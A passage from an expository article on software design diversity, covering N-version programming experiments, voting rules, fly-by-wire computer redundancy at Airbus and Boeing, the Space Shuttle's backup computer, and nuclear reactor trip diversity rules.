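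### From the average pair to a particular pair

E[θ²] is an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, but an operator has only one pair. *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) analyses a specific pair instead. Each finished program either fails on a given input or does not. The probability that both fail on the same input is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failures over the inputs. The covariance may be negative even if both programs were developed by the same method.

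Bishop reports that dependence between pairs of faults in the reactor programs ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the most negative cases, one program's fault could only change a correct 0 to a 1, and the other's could only change a correct 1 to a 0, so the two faults could never cause failures on the same input.

Measuring the covariance directly is about as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system, because joint failures are rare. Dividing the inputs into classes and testing each version separately in each class partly solves this problem. If two versions both failed on 10% of inputs in a hard class and 0.01% elsewhere, as in the example, multiplying their failure rates within each class would give a joint failure rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, not the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ from multiplying the overall rates. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use such a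 figure to limit what a developer may claim. It is not a safe estimate, because difficulty probably varies within each class too, and testers may not know where the hard class is.

The reliability of the individual versions is a poor substitute for this information. Suppose a better development process reduces the failure probability of a version in the example from 0.0011 to 0.0002. If it does this by reducing θ on the hard inputs from 0.1 to 0.01, two versions fail together with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. If it instead makes nine tenths of the hard inputs easy and leaves the rest unchanged, the probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, ten times higher.

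Real data show no consistent relationship between the reliability of the versions and the benefit of diversity either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, removed the least reliable Knight–Leveson programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The benefit of two-out-of-three voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 92 after fifteen. In data from a later NASA experiment, the benefit tended to be smaller when the versions were more reliable. These results make it hard to rely on Hatton's argument that diversity becomes a better investment as reliability targets rise.

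Any measured covariance also goes out of date when a component changes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. They warn that retraining could remove a network's ability to compensate for another component's failures, but they did not test this.

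Finally, neither model distinguishes between matching and differing wrong outputs. Eckhardt and Lee treated the two alike because they were considering systems such as flight control, where they assumed that nothing could safely take over after a detected failure. For other systems the difference matters a great deal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite work from the 1990s on character recognition in which the benefit of diversity depended on whether the failures were identical.

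## The NASA four-university experiment and the choice of a voting rule

When several versions fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, the result depends on how the voter combines them. Researchers have compared several voting rules on 20 programs that student teams began writing for NASA in 1985. They also used the programs to test failure independence a second time, on a larger task than Knight and Leveson's.

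### Twenty programs for one set of sensors

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) is the main report on the experiment. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified the programs. Each program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight accelerometers, mounted in pairs on the four upright faces of a half-octahedron. It must also detect failed sensors and exclude them from the calculation.

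Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that teams of two graduate students had ten weeks to write each program in Pascal. The programs went through 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases before the main test. The abstract of *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults found in system testing. Fewer than 12% were positively correlated, although one shared fault affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

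Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, analysed how the finished programs behaved on 920,746 further inputs. Exactly one program failed on 53,933 inputs, exactly two on 21,173, and three to eight on 372. Two or more programs therefore failed together on 21,545 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, the number would have been roughly 2,800.

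These counts give an average failure probability of 0.0053 for a single program and 0.00041 for a two-out-of-three majority of randomly chosen programs. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 13, but the factor would have been more than 100 if the programs had failed independently. The Knight–Leveson data show a comparable reduction, by a factor of 19.

Some of the coincident failures came from similar mistakes. The programs look for bad sensors by making six pairwise comparisons among the four faces. Five of the 20 programs mishandled the case in which four comparisons fail, generally because their programmers had assumed it could not happen. But Walker and Caglayan attribute the dependence to related mistakes in only 14 pairs of programs, and to unrelated mistakes in 17. Several different faults showed up when the sensors were badly misaligned or the tolerance between them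 was tight, so these inputs were hard in the sense of the Eckhardt–Lee model.

The two programs that failed together most often came from UCLA and Illinois. Both neglected to mark their best estimate of acceleration as undefined after declaring that the sensor system had failed. Walker and Caglayan list them among the pairs with related mistakes, but their data show that these two matching faults never caused failures on the same input. The coincident failures must have come mostly from the Illinois program's fault and a different fault in the UCLA program, a wrongly initialised variable. A reviewer who looked only for similar mistakes would have missed this combination.

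### The same problem seventeen years later

In 2002, undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, in 34 teams of four, wrote C programs for the same task from a corrected specification. Their acceptance tests were about as demanding as NASA's certification. Cai and colleagues ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0014.

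Two programs failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made more than two fail. All 57 coincidences involved one badly written program, whose programmers had typed in some intermediate results for a particular test case instead of computing them. The total is close to the 63 or so coincidences that independence would predict, but the individual pairs fit the prediction less well. One pair failed together 25 times, against about 8 expected, while another never failed together, against about 17 expected. With only four failing programs, the close match in the total may well be luck.

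Cai and colleagues credit the improvement to the cleaner specification, better training and a better-controlled process. All of these changed at once, along with the programming language and the team size, so nobody can tell which mattered. Some shared mistakes recurred despite the change of country and decade. For example, 11 teams in the NASA project and four in Hong Kong forgot to discard all but the lowest 12 bits of a sensor reading.

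The paper also claims that three-version voting reduced failures by a factor of about 15,000, which is much too high. The calculation divides the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But two versions that fail together form a failed majority in all 32 groups that contain them. Counting all of these gives a factor of about 460. A second estimate, 900 to 20,000, has the same problem, because it assumes that a group of three is 11 times as reliable as a pair that fails only when both members do. On these data, the group of three fails three times as often as the pair. A factor of 460 is still impressive and much better than NASA's 13.

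### Voting rules and acceptance tests

Suppose five programs, A to E, calculate the same quantity and return 20, 20, 21, 23 and 50. The correct value is 21, so only C is right, but the voter receives only the five outputs.

Exact majority voting looks for a value that more than half of the programs returned. Here, no three programs returned the same value, so the voter reports a failure. The rule assumes that most programs are right and that correct outputs match. If three programs return the same wrong answer, the voter selects it.

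Consensus voting, also called plurality voting, takes the value with the most supporters even if they are not a majority. Here it returns 20, which is wrong, because two matching errors are enough to win if the remaining programs disagree with one another. If the correct value had been 20, consensus voting would have found it and majority voting would not. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister describe consensus voting as always at least as good as majority voting, but they count every failure as equally unsafe. If a system can stop safely when its programs disagree, getting no answer from majority voting may be better than getting a guess from consensus voting.

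A voter can also use median selection, which sorts the numerical outputs and takes the middle one, in this case 21. No two outputs need to match. If at most two of the five programs are wrong, the median is either a correct output or lies between two correct outputs. Median selection fails when most of the programs err in the same direction, even by different amounts. If A had returned 30, the median would have been 23.

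Maximum likelihood voting, which Y. W. Leung proposed in 1995, uses each program's record. Let pᵢ be the probability that program i is correct, and let r be the number of possible outputs. The rule assumes that the programs fail independently and that all r − 1 wrong outputs are equally likely. If some value is correct, each program that returned it did so with probability pᵢ, and each of the others gave its particular wrong output with probability (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1). Multiplying these probabilities and dropping the factors common to every candidate leaves a score for each value:

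score = product of (r − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the programs that returned it.

Suppose A and B are right 70% of the time, C 99%, and D and E 90%, with r = 4 because the voter received four different values. A and B each contribute 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7, so 20 scores 7 × 7 = 49. The value 21 scores 3 × 0.99/0.01 = 297, while 23 and 50 score 27 each. The scores total 400, so the voter gives 21 a 74% chance of being correct and returns it. If A and B had been right 90% of the time, 20 would have scored 27 × 27 = 729 and won.

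Multiplying the scores treats A and B as independent evidence. If they share a fault, B's agreement adds little, and the score for 20 is too high. The rule is therefore weakest when two programs with good records give the same wrong answer. If all the programs are equally reliable, and right more often than one time in r, the rule chooses the same value as consensus voting.

A recovery block works without a vote. It runs the program with the best record first and applies an acceptance test to the output, such as a check that the value is below 40. If the output fails, the next-best program runs, and so on. Here C runs first, and its output of 21 passes. An output of 35 would also have passed. A recovery block therefore fails when the test misses the errors the programs make, or when every program fails the test.

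Walker and Caglayan modelled recovery blocks built from the NASA programs, assuming that the acceptance test's misses are independent of the programs' failures. If the test misses 5% of wrong outputs, recovery blocks outperform majority voting when there are fewer than about five versions. If it misses 0.5%, they do so up to about ten versions, and if it misses half, they never do. A fairly good test can therefore replace several extra programs. But this result depends heavily on the independence assumption, and the experiment had just found that the programs' own failures were not independent of one another.

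The consensus recovery block combines the two approaches by voting first and using the acceptance test only if the vote fails. In the example, an exact majority vote has no winner, so C runs and the test accepts its answer of 21. A consensus vote returns the wrong answer, 20, and the test never runs. The combination therefore protects no better than voting alone against matching wrong answers that win the first vote.

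### Results for maximum likelihood voting

Kim and colleagues tested all of these voting rules except median selection on the NASA programs as they were before independent acceptance testing. The programs' failure rates at that stage ranged from 0.4% to 63%, which made shared failures easy to observe. The researchers estimated each program's reliability on 500 random cases and evaluated groups of three, five and seven programs on another 500.

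Maximum likelihood voting usually beat both majority and consensus voting, especially when the programs in a group differed a lot in reliability. Its advantage over consensus voting shrank as the groups grew. It was also usually at least as good as the best program in the group, while the other two rules usually were not, particularly in small groups. A majority vote gives every program the same weight, so two poor programs can outvote an excellent one.

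There were exceptions. One group of five contained a program that was right on all 500 cases, while maximum likelihood voting was right on 481, exact majority voting on 486 and consensus voting on 494. Kim and colleagues say that such exceptions raise safety concerns about using maximum likelihood voting where lives depend on it. They also note that it requires extra testing to estimate each program's reliability.

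Recovery blocks performed worse in this study than Walker and Caglayan's model might suggest. Kim and colleagues used one of the NASA programs as the acceptance test, so the test's errors could be correlated with those of the programs it checked. With a test that was right 93% of the time, the recovery block was only slightly better than the test itself. Consensus recovery blocks became more competitive with maximum likelihood voting as the groups grew.

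### When correct programs disagree

Any rule that compares outputs needs a criterion for when two outputs count as the same. Rounding can make correct outputs differ slightly, so voters usually accept small differences, but this tolerance can hide errors. Kim and colleagues give an example with one output of 3.4 and four of 3.3, which all count as equal if the tolerance is wide enough. If the correct answer is 3.5, give or take 0.1, only the 3.4 is acceptable, and a voter that picks one of the five outputs at random has a one in five chance of returning it.

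A tolerance on the outputs cannot help if a small rounding difference changes a decision inside the program. Suppose a program opens a valve if a calculated temperature is at least 100 degrees. One correct version calculates 99.9999 and keeps the valve shut, and another calculates 100.0001 and opens it, though both calculations are accurate enough. This is called the consistent comparison problem. If a program makes several such comparisons, three correct versions may take three different paths and leave the voter without a majority. A version that stores its earlier decisions may continue to produce different outputs from the others long after the temperature has moved away from the threshold.

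Lowering the threshold to 99.99 does not solve the problem, because two versions can then calculate values on either side of 99.99. Knight and Leveson's comparison function used rounding, which made such disagreements rarer but could not rule them out, since two nearly equal numbers may still round to different values.

A more reliable remedy is for the versions to exchange their calculated temperatures, agree on one value and use it for the comparison. But then every version must calculate the temperature at the same stage, which limits how differently the teams can design their programs. An error in the agreed value also affects every version. If engineers accept the disagreements instead, they need a voter that does not permanently exclude a version for being outvoted near a threshold.

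### Running one program on several inputs

Paul Ammann and John Knight developed data diversity, which varies the inputs instead of the program. A routine first re-expresses the input in a form that should lead to the same answer or an equally acceptable one. In the launch interceptor problem, for example, moving every radar point by the same amount leaves all distances, angles and areas unchanged. Small random changes within the radar's measurement error would also be reasonable.

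The program can retry with the new input after an acceptance test rejects its first output, like a recovery block with only one program. Alternatively, several copies can run at once on different forms of the input, and a voter can combine their outputs. Neither method requires writing more programs, but developers have to find a safe way to re-express the input.

The method works if re-expression moves the input out of the region where the program fails. The regions that Ammann and Knight mapped were solid blocks, so a very small change to an input deep inside one would leave it there. This may help explain why, in their experiment, slightly changing the inputs helped much more with some faults than with others. A program that uses the wrong formula everywhere will probably fail on every form of the input. Near a threshold, a small change to the input may change the correct answer, which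 brings back the consistent comparison problem.

Walker and Caglayan use a similar idea to construct acceptance tests. To check a sorting program, for example, they shuffle the list and run the program again, since the order of the input should not affect the output. For the acceleration estimate in the NASA problem, they add random values to the sensor measurements, chosen so that the estimate should not change. If the second answer differs from the first, at least one is wrong, but the test cannot detect a mistake that the program repeats on every variant.

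### Three versions or one good version

Les Hatton argued in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) that diverse channels are significantly better than even a state-of-the-art single program, especially when failures are expensive. Littlewood and colleagues explain his reasoning as a comparison between spending a budget on several versions of ordinary quality and spending it on one exceptionally good program. Voting is the better choice if it reduces failures by a larger factor than the extra effort would have in a single program, even if the versions do not fail independently.

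In the Knight–Leveson data, that effort would have had to make the average program 19 times more reliable to match voting. This is a demanding target, which gives Hatton's argument much of its force. But the factor is not a constant that a project manager can look up. Littlewood and colleagues calculated it separately for six conditions in the NASA experiment:

| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | One version fails | Majority of three fails | Reduction |
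|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4.3 times |
| 0 | Yes | 0.000472 | 0.00014 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No | 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | Yes | 0.006387 | 0.0001 | 64 times |
| 2 | No | 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | Yes | 0.028928 | 0.0024 | 12 times |

If spending three times as much on one program made it three times as reliable, voting would be better in five of the six conditions, but in only two if the spending made the program ten times as reliable. The individual programs failed most often in those two conditions, which is the opposite of the trend Hatton expected. A few bad programs may also account for much of the large reductions. Cai and colleagues point out that a single initialisation fault caused more than half of the failures in the NASA experiment. Voting works well against one such program, but better testing might have found the fault.

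Littlewood and colleagues judged the claim that diversity is always more cost-effective "not trustworthy" unless somebody can measure the dependence between versions and predict how it changes as the versions improve. They conceded that neither experiment had set out to study this question. Their criticism does not show that one good program is better, and the better choice may differ between projects.

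In 2001, Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he found that a fixed development period was almost always better spent on one program than divided among three.

There is little evidence about actual costs. Campbell, Deimel and colleagues, who described the NASA experiment, left cost-effectiveness to a possible companion experiment. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, summarise a cost study which found that, unless the voter was perfect, only recovery blocks and consensus recovery blocks were cost-effective. That study assumed that the versions failed independently.

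## Fly-by-wire aircraft: dissimilar computers and wrong majorities

Aircraft manufacturers had to decide whether to write one flight-control program or several, without good evidence about which was worth the money. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the elevators, ailerons and other surfaces. A design fault that stopped all the computers at once could leave the pilots with very little control. Airbus guarded against this by writing several different programs for each aircraft. Boeing wrote one program for the 777 and ran it on three kinds of processor.

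### What the rules ask for

Section 25.1309 of the American rules for large airliners and the European section with the same number require a manufacturer to show that any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences is "extremely improbable". Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, translate this into a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Section 25.671 adds that no single failure of the flight controls may be catastrophic, and generally neither may a single failure combined with one that has stayed hidden. Section 25.671 applies however improbable the failure is, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy it by arguing that a component almost never fails.

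The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised both sections in August 2024, in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), issued the same month, describes acceptable ways to comply with section 25.1309, but manufacturers may propose others.

Airbus assesses physical faults both quantitatively and qualitatively, but it assesses design faults only qualitatively, without calculating a probability (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*). Operating experience could not have shown that the probability was low enough anyway. By the arithmetic that Littlewood and colleagues used for testing, 99% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown a little over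 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. Even without a catastrophic flight-control failure, those hours would only support a claimed rate of about one failure per nine million hours, more than a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The safety case for an Airbus relies on the manufacturer following a strict development process, rather than on multiplying one program's failure probability by another's, which Knight and Leveson warned against. Separate guidelines set out this process for aircraft systems (ARP4754), software (DO-178) and electronic hardware (DO-254). The strictest level, A, applies to flight controls.

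According to Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, the current software standard, DO-178C, recognises that it is usually impossible to measure how dissimilar two programs are or how much protection the difference provides. It also recognises that work done before the programs diverge, such as writing their common requirements, can put the same error into both. Manufacturers therefore usually treat dissimilarity as additional protection, beyond what the rest of the standard achieves. A companion guideline, ARP4761, offers techniques for finding components that might fail together but does not describe how to protect software against such failures.

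The rules do allow some credit for dissimilarity. Traverse and colleagues say that designs are not clearly required to tolerate design faults, unless the manufacturer wants to reduce its development assurance effort. A manufacturer with two sufficiently independent designs may thus be able to develop them less rigorously than it would a single one. Avizienis similarly suggested in 1984 that combining less thoroughly tested versions might save money. Airbus did not use this credit for its flight controls. Briere and colleagues describe the basic rule as making the software as well as possible, with dissimilarity as an extra precaution that does not reduce the effort.

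### Airbus: different protection for wrong commands and for lost computers

The Airbus A310 of the early 1980s had digital controls only for its slats, flaps and spoilers. The crew could manage without them, so those computers were allowed to shut down but never to move a surface by themselves. The A320, certified in 1988, put all the control surfaces under electrical control, and its system had to remain available in all circumstances. Its designers therefore had to prevent both a wrong command, which could drive an elevator to its limit, and the loss of every computer, and they used a different kind of dissimilarity against each.

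Each computer is divided into two lanes to stop wrong commands, and each lane has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. The command lane controls the surface, and the monitoring lane checks the command lane. If their results differ by more than a set threshold for long enough, relays disconnect the computer's outputs. Another computer, already running in standby, then takes over almost instantly.

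Setting the threshold is difficult for the same reason as setting the tolerance in a voter. The Airbus engineers allow for all known inaccuracies, such as small differences between sensors, and then work out what an error just below the threshold would do to the aircraft's handling and structure. They therefore have to decide how large an error the aircraft can withstand, rather than when two results are "the same" in the abstract.

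Two lanes cannot form a majority, so when they disagree, nobody knows which is right. Both stop, and the aircraft relies on its other computers. The remaining danger is that both lanes make the same mistake at the same time. To make this less likely, Airbus gives them different software, although Traverse and colleagues say their hardware is basically the same design.

Different software in the two lanes does not prevent all the computers from shutting down, and might even make unnecessary shutdowns more common. Airbus uses two types of computer to guard against a total shutdown. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which Thomson-CSF built around Motorola's 68010 processor, and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), which SFENA and Aerospatiale built around Intel's 80186. With two types of computer and two lanes in each, the aircraft carries four software packages,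 although one would functionally suffice, according to Briere and colleagues. Any one of the five computers can fly the aircraft safely.

On the later A340-600, the first primary computer normally controls pitch. If it or one of its actuators fails, the second primary computer takes over, using different actuators and hydraulic circuits. The secondary computers, which have a different design, are next in line. Three of these four computers would be enough to meet the safety objectives, and the fourth allows an airline to dispatch the aircraft with one already broken.

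The two types of computer have different functional specifications, so they are not versions in the sense of N-version programming. On the A320 and A340, one type contains the elaborate control laws, the rules that turn stick movements into surface movements. These laws use feedback from the aircraft and include protections, for example against stalling. The other type contains only direct laws, which move a surface in proportion to the stick, so it cannot repeat a mistake in an elaborate law. Briere and colleagues say that Airbus separated the laws to enhance dissimilarity, and Traverse and colleagues also consider the simpler computers more robust.

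This weakens the objection that a common specification carries its errors into every version, but does not remove it. The same company decides what the aircraft should do and describes the computers' functions in its own graphical specification language. On the A340, a tool partly automated the translation of these diagrams into code for the primary computers, using one translator for the command lane and another for the monitoring lane. Programmers coded the secondary computers by hand. Using two translators protects against a mistake in one of them, but both would reproduce a mistake in a diagram that both lanes used. By the A340-600, automatic tools were producing a significant part of the code for both types of computer.

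Isolating the teams can even make their designs more alike. Traverse and colleagues report that so few electronics suppliers remained that two teams choosing components independently were increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had its teams agree to choose different components, a departure from the isolation that Avizienis and his colleagues had emphasized.

### What happened in service

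Traverse and colleagues give two cases as evidence for using two types of computer. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both ELACs stopped working. A batch of ELACs contained a component whose operating temperature range did not quite match its specification. On an A340 flight, an unusual hardware failure of a single component disabled the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them.

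Both cases support the use of different hardware, since in each the computers of one type failed together. They provide little evidence about different software, because neither failure started with a programming fault. An aircraft running identical programs on two kinds of hardware might have handled both failures just as well.

A more worrying case occurred on 14 June 2020, when China Airlines flight CI202, an Airbus A330, landed at Taipei. Ashmore and colleagues report that all three primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew quickly applied full manual braking and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

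The A330 also had secondary computers of a different type, but they did not preserve those three functions. A dissimilar computer can back up only the functions it can perform itself. Giving the second type fewer functions makes it simpler and more robust, but it also leaves more functions to the first type alone. The software involved had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without anyone observing this problem.

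Airbus also has defences that don't depend on the computers' designs. It places the A320's flight-control computers in three different locations and runs some wiring under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment, so that damage in one place does not disable the whole system. It divides the power supply between separate networks. The early fly-by-wire aircraft also kept a mechanical link to the rudder and horizontal stabiliser, and later types replaced that link with an electrical back-up. Slides by Airbus (2004) list this last resort under "No credit for certification", so the company had to show that the rest of the system was safe enough without it.

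### Boeing 777: one program on three processors

*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy for all the hardware in Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner: the computing system, the electrical and hydraulic power and the communication paths. Three digital primary flight computers calculate the control commands, and each has three lanes with different processors. A fault in one processor design would therefore affect only one lane in each computer.

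Boeing had intended the software to differ too. The original three languages were C, Ada and PLM, according to Pilgrim, an engineer at BAE Systems, which supplied the flight computers. The teams wrote early prototypes separately, but the production aircraft has a single program in a subset of Ada, compiled for three kinds of processor. The change came late in development, apparently in large part because of decisions at the FAA.

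Three processors and three compilers protect against errors below the level of the source program. If one compiler translates a multiplication incorrectly, the lane that uses it will produce a wrong number, which will differ from the results of the other two. But if the programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, all three compilers will translate the mistake correctly and all nine lanes will calculate the same wrong command. Against such faults, Boeing relied on developing and testing one program well, much as Hatton's critics recommended.

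It is hard to say how much protection Boeing gave up. Bishop's findings on programming languages suggest it was not much. But Ashmore and colleagues cite a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. In that study, using different languages did make the failures more diverse. For example, programmers were more likely to get a loop wrong in C than in Pascal. Ashmore and colleagues point out that hobby programmers wrote these programs, and a rigorous aviation process would presumably catch most such errors.

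The 777 does have dissimilarity outside its main program. According to FlightGlobal, its four actuator control units are primarily analogue. They read the positions of the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and can pass the pilot's commands to the actuators without the primary computers. So both manufacturers provided a simpler way to fly the aircraft, Airbus in a second type of digital computer and Boeing in electronics that do not run the main program.

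### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle kept the two uses of redundancy almost completely separate. According to Military Embedded Systems, four of its five flight computers ran identical software, while the fifth ran a separately written program to protect against a software fault common to the other four.

The four copies dealt with hardware failures. According to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, they had to detect every failure affecting a flight-critical function as long as more than two computers were running. Majority voting happened physically at the actuators, each of which received separate hydraulic inputs from the four computers. When one computer sent a bad command, the inputs from the other three pushed harder. If the difference in pressure was large enough and lasted long enough, the system bypassed the outvoted input.

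If all four computers had the same software fault, however, all four inputs would push together in the wrong direction. Ashmore and colleagues describe such a fault in a front-line military aircraft that had been thoroughly tested and had dozens in service. All its computers failed and restarted whenever it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to keep flying until the computers restarted, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers discovered the fault only because a weapons test needed unusually extensive recordings.

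A separate back-up program creates new problems because it has to follow the main program to be able to take over from it. The Shuttle's first orbital launch, in April 1981, was postponed by two days because the back-up computer could not synchronise with the other four. The problem was in the connection between the two programs, which would not have existed with only one program, rather than in the flight functions of either.

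The three designs put their differences in different places:

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Two types, one for each type of computer | Three types, one for each lane | One type |
| Flight-control programs | Four | One, compiled for three processors | Two |
| Simpler or separate fall-back | Direct laws in one type of computer, plus a mechanical link | Mainly analogue actuator units | Back-up program in the fifth computer |
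| A fault that could still affect all the main computers | An error in the aircraft's requirements or sensor data | An error in the source program, requirements or sensor data | An error in the processor design, requirements or sensor data |

However different their programs are, the computers all depend on sensors for the aircraft's speed and attitude. A correct program can give a dangerous command if its sensor data is wrong.

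### Two frozen sensors against one good one

Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014 when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Each sensor is a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. The two vanes stuck at similar angles, so their readings matched each other but not the reading from the working sensor.

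Suppose, using invented figures, that the three sensors read 4.5, 4.6 and 2.0 degrees, and only the last reading is right. A rule that discards the reading furthest from the others will discard the correct one. Taking the median also fails, because it gives 4.5. The flight-control computers on flight 1829 similarly used the readings from the two frozen sensors.

The frozen readings were harmless at first because they had been correct when the vanes stuck. But an aircraft stalls at a smaller angle as its Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, so the computers lower the limit. As the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, the limit fell below the frozen readings. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and pushed the nose down, although the pilot was pulling back on the stick. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.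 They regained normal control by switching off part of the air data system, which made the computers revert to a simpler control law without that protection.

More programs would not have helped, because a second team working from the same specification would also have trusted two matching sensors over one. The stall protection responded as its designers intended to the angle it received. Giving each program its own sensor would not have been enough either. Ashmore and colleagues note that similar sensors in different positions on an aircraft sample nearly the same situation, and the two vanes on flight 1829 had been exposed to the same weather. A measurement that cold and moisture affect differently, such as an estimate of the angle from the aircraft's motion, might have helped.

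Airbus already used this kind of check for pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls. When only one inertial unit is left to measure it, the computers use the measured rate to estimate the load on the aircraft and compare that estimate with readings from separate accelerometers. A frozen vane cannot affect an accelerometer, so agreement between the two kinds of instrument is better evidence than agreement between two vanes.

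Bad data from a single source can also get past the computers without a majority. In October 2008, one of the three air data and inertial units on a Qantas A330 began sending random spikes, and the aircraft pitched nose-down twice, losing up to 650 feet during the first recovery. Early analysis by Australian investigators identified this unit as the likely origin. The other two units were good, but the computers' filtering still let the bad values through. The rule that combines the inputs can therefore matter as much as the number of inputs, and running the same rule on several computers will not correct a flaw in it.

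### One software version across a fleet

In late November 2025, Airbus asked airlines to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after one pitched down without a pilot command the month before. Airbus had concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected ELACs with a particular recent software version, and most of the aircraft only needed to return to the previous version.

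Radiation is a physical cause that would not normally strike two computers at the same moment, but the software made it a common problem because every ELAC with that version had the same weakness. The SECs on each aircraft help protect it against losing all of its computers. Airlines still had to modify much of the fleet at once, because using dissimilar computers within each aircraft does not make the aircraft different from one another.

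Ashmore and colleagues suggest that running an older version of a program beside the newest one is sometimes an easy way to get some diversity. On the A320, this might have left one of the two ELACs unaffected. They limit the idea to updates that only improve performance, because an older version would bring back any safety fault the newer one had corrected. The two versions would also share any fault not yet discovered in either.

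## Nuclear protection systems: diversity required by rule

Aviation rules do not clearly require an aircraft to tolerate a design fault, and they leave the choice of dissimilar computers to the manufacturer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter about one function of a nuclear plant, the reactor "trip", in which a protection system inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction when something goes wrong. The NRC requires commercial reactors cooled by ordinary water to also have equipment that is diverse from the trip system and can act if the trip fails. It recommended this rule in the same year that a reactor twice failed to trip automatically.

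### The Salem failures and the rule that followed

On 22 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey was at 20% power during a routine startup when its operators tripped it by hand. According to an NRC analysis, investigators looked into why the operators had done this but did not discover that both trip breakers had failed. These breakers cut the power that holds the control rods out of the core. Three days later, at 12% power, low water in a steam generator produced a valid trip signal, and again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. In both events, the same mechanical latch had stuck in each breaker.

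Two redundant breakers had therefore failed together twice in three days because of poor maintenance, not a programming mistake. The task force that studied the event proposed adding a second, diverse trip system to reactors made by Westinghouse. According to NRC minutes of a meeting with the task force, W. Kerr asked how this would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. The same staff might also have neglected a different mechanism, even though it would not have had the same latch.

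The NRC also acted on the maintenance problem. Its *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* lists the areas where plant owners had to act, including reviews after every trip and testing after maintenance. A proper review on 22 February might have revealed the stuck breakers before they were needed again.

The "ATWS" in that title stands for "anticipated transient without scram". An anticipated transient is a disturbance that operators expect at least once in a plant's life, such as the loss of outside power, and a scram is another name for a trip. In July 1983, an NRC staff paper recommended a final rule on ATWS. The most frequent public comment was that no rule was needed, but that any rule should be the version proposed by a group of utilities. The staff adopted most of that version.

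The rule, section 50.62 of the federal regulations on nuclear plants (eCFR, the government's online edition), requires every pressurised water reactor, the type at Salem, to have equipment that automatically starts the auxiliary feedwater system and shuts off the turbine when a trip appears to have failed. This equipment cools the reactor instead of trying again to insert the rods, so it does not depend on the part that has just failed.

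The backup system must be diverse from the reactor trip system, from the sensor output to the final actuation device. The requirement doesn't cover the sensors, so both systems may use the same ones. A failure like the one on Lufthansa flight 1829, where two frozen sensors gave the computers false readings, could therefore affect both systems.

Engineers soon disagreed about how different "diverse" equipment had to be. Boiling water reactors, the other common type, must have an alternative system for inserting the rods. Some plants used the same model of trip unit in this system as in the normal one. NRC correspondence on the dispute quotes guidance that called for equipment diversity "to the extent reasonable and practicable". The plants' owners argued that replacing the units would cost a great deal for a negligible benefit. They lost their appeal in September 1990, and in a 1991 letter,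 *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements*, the NRC asked one of them to confirm that its trip units complied.

### The four points of 1993

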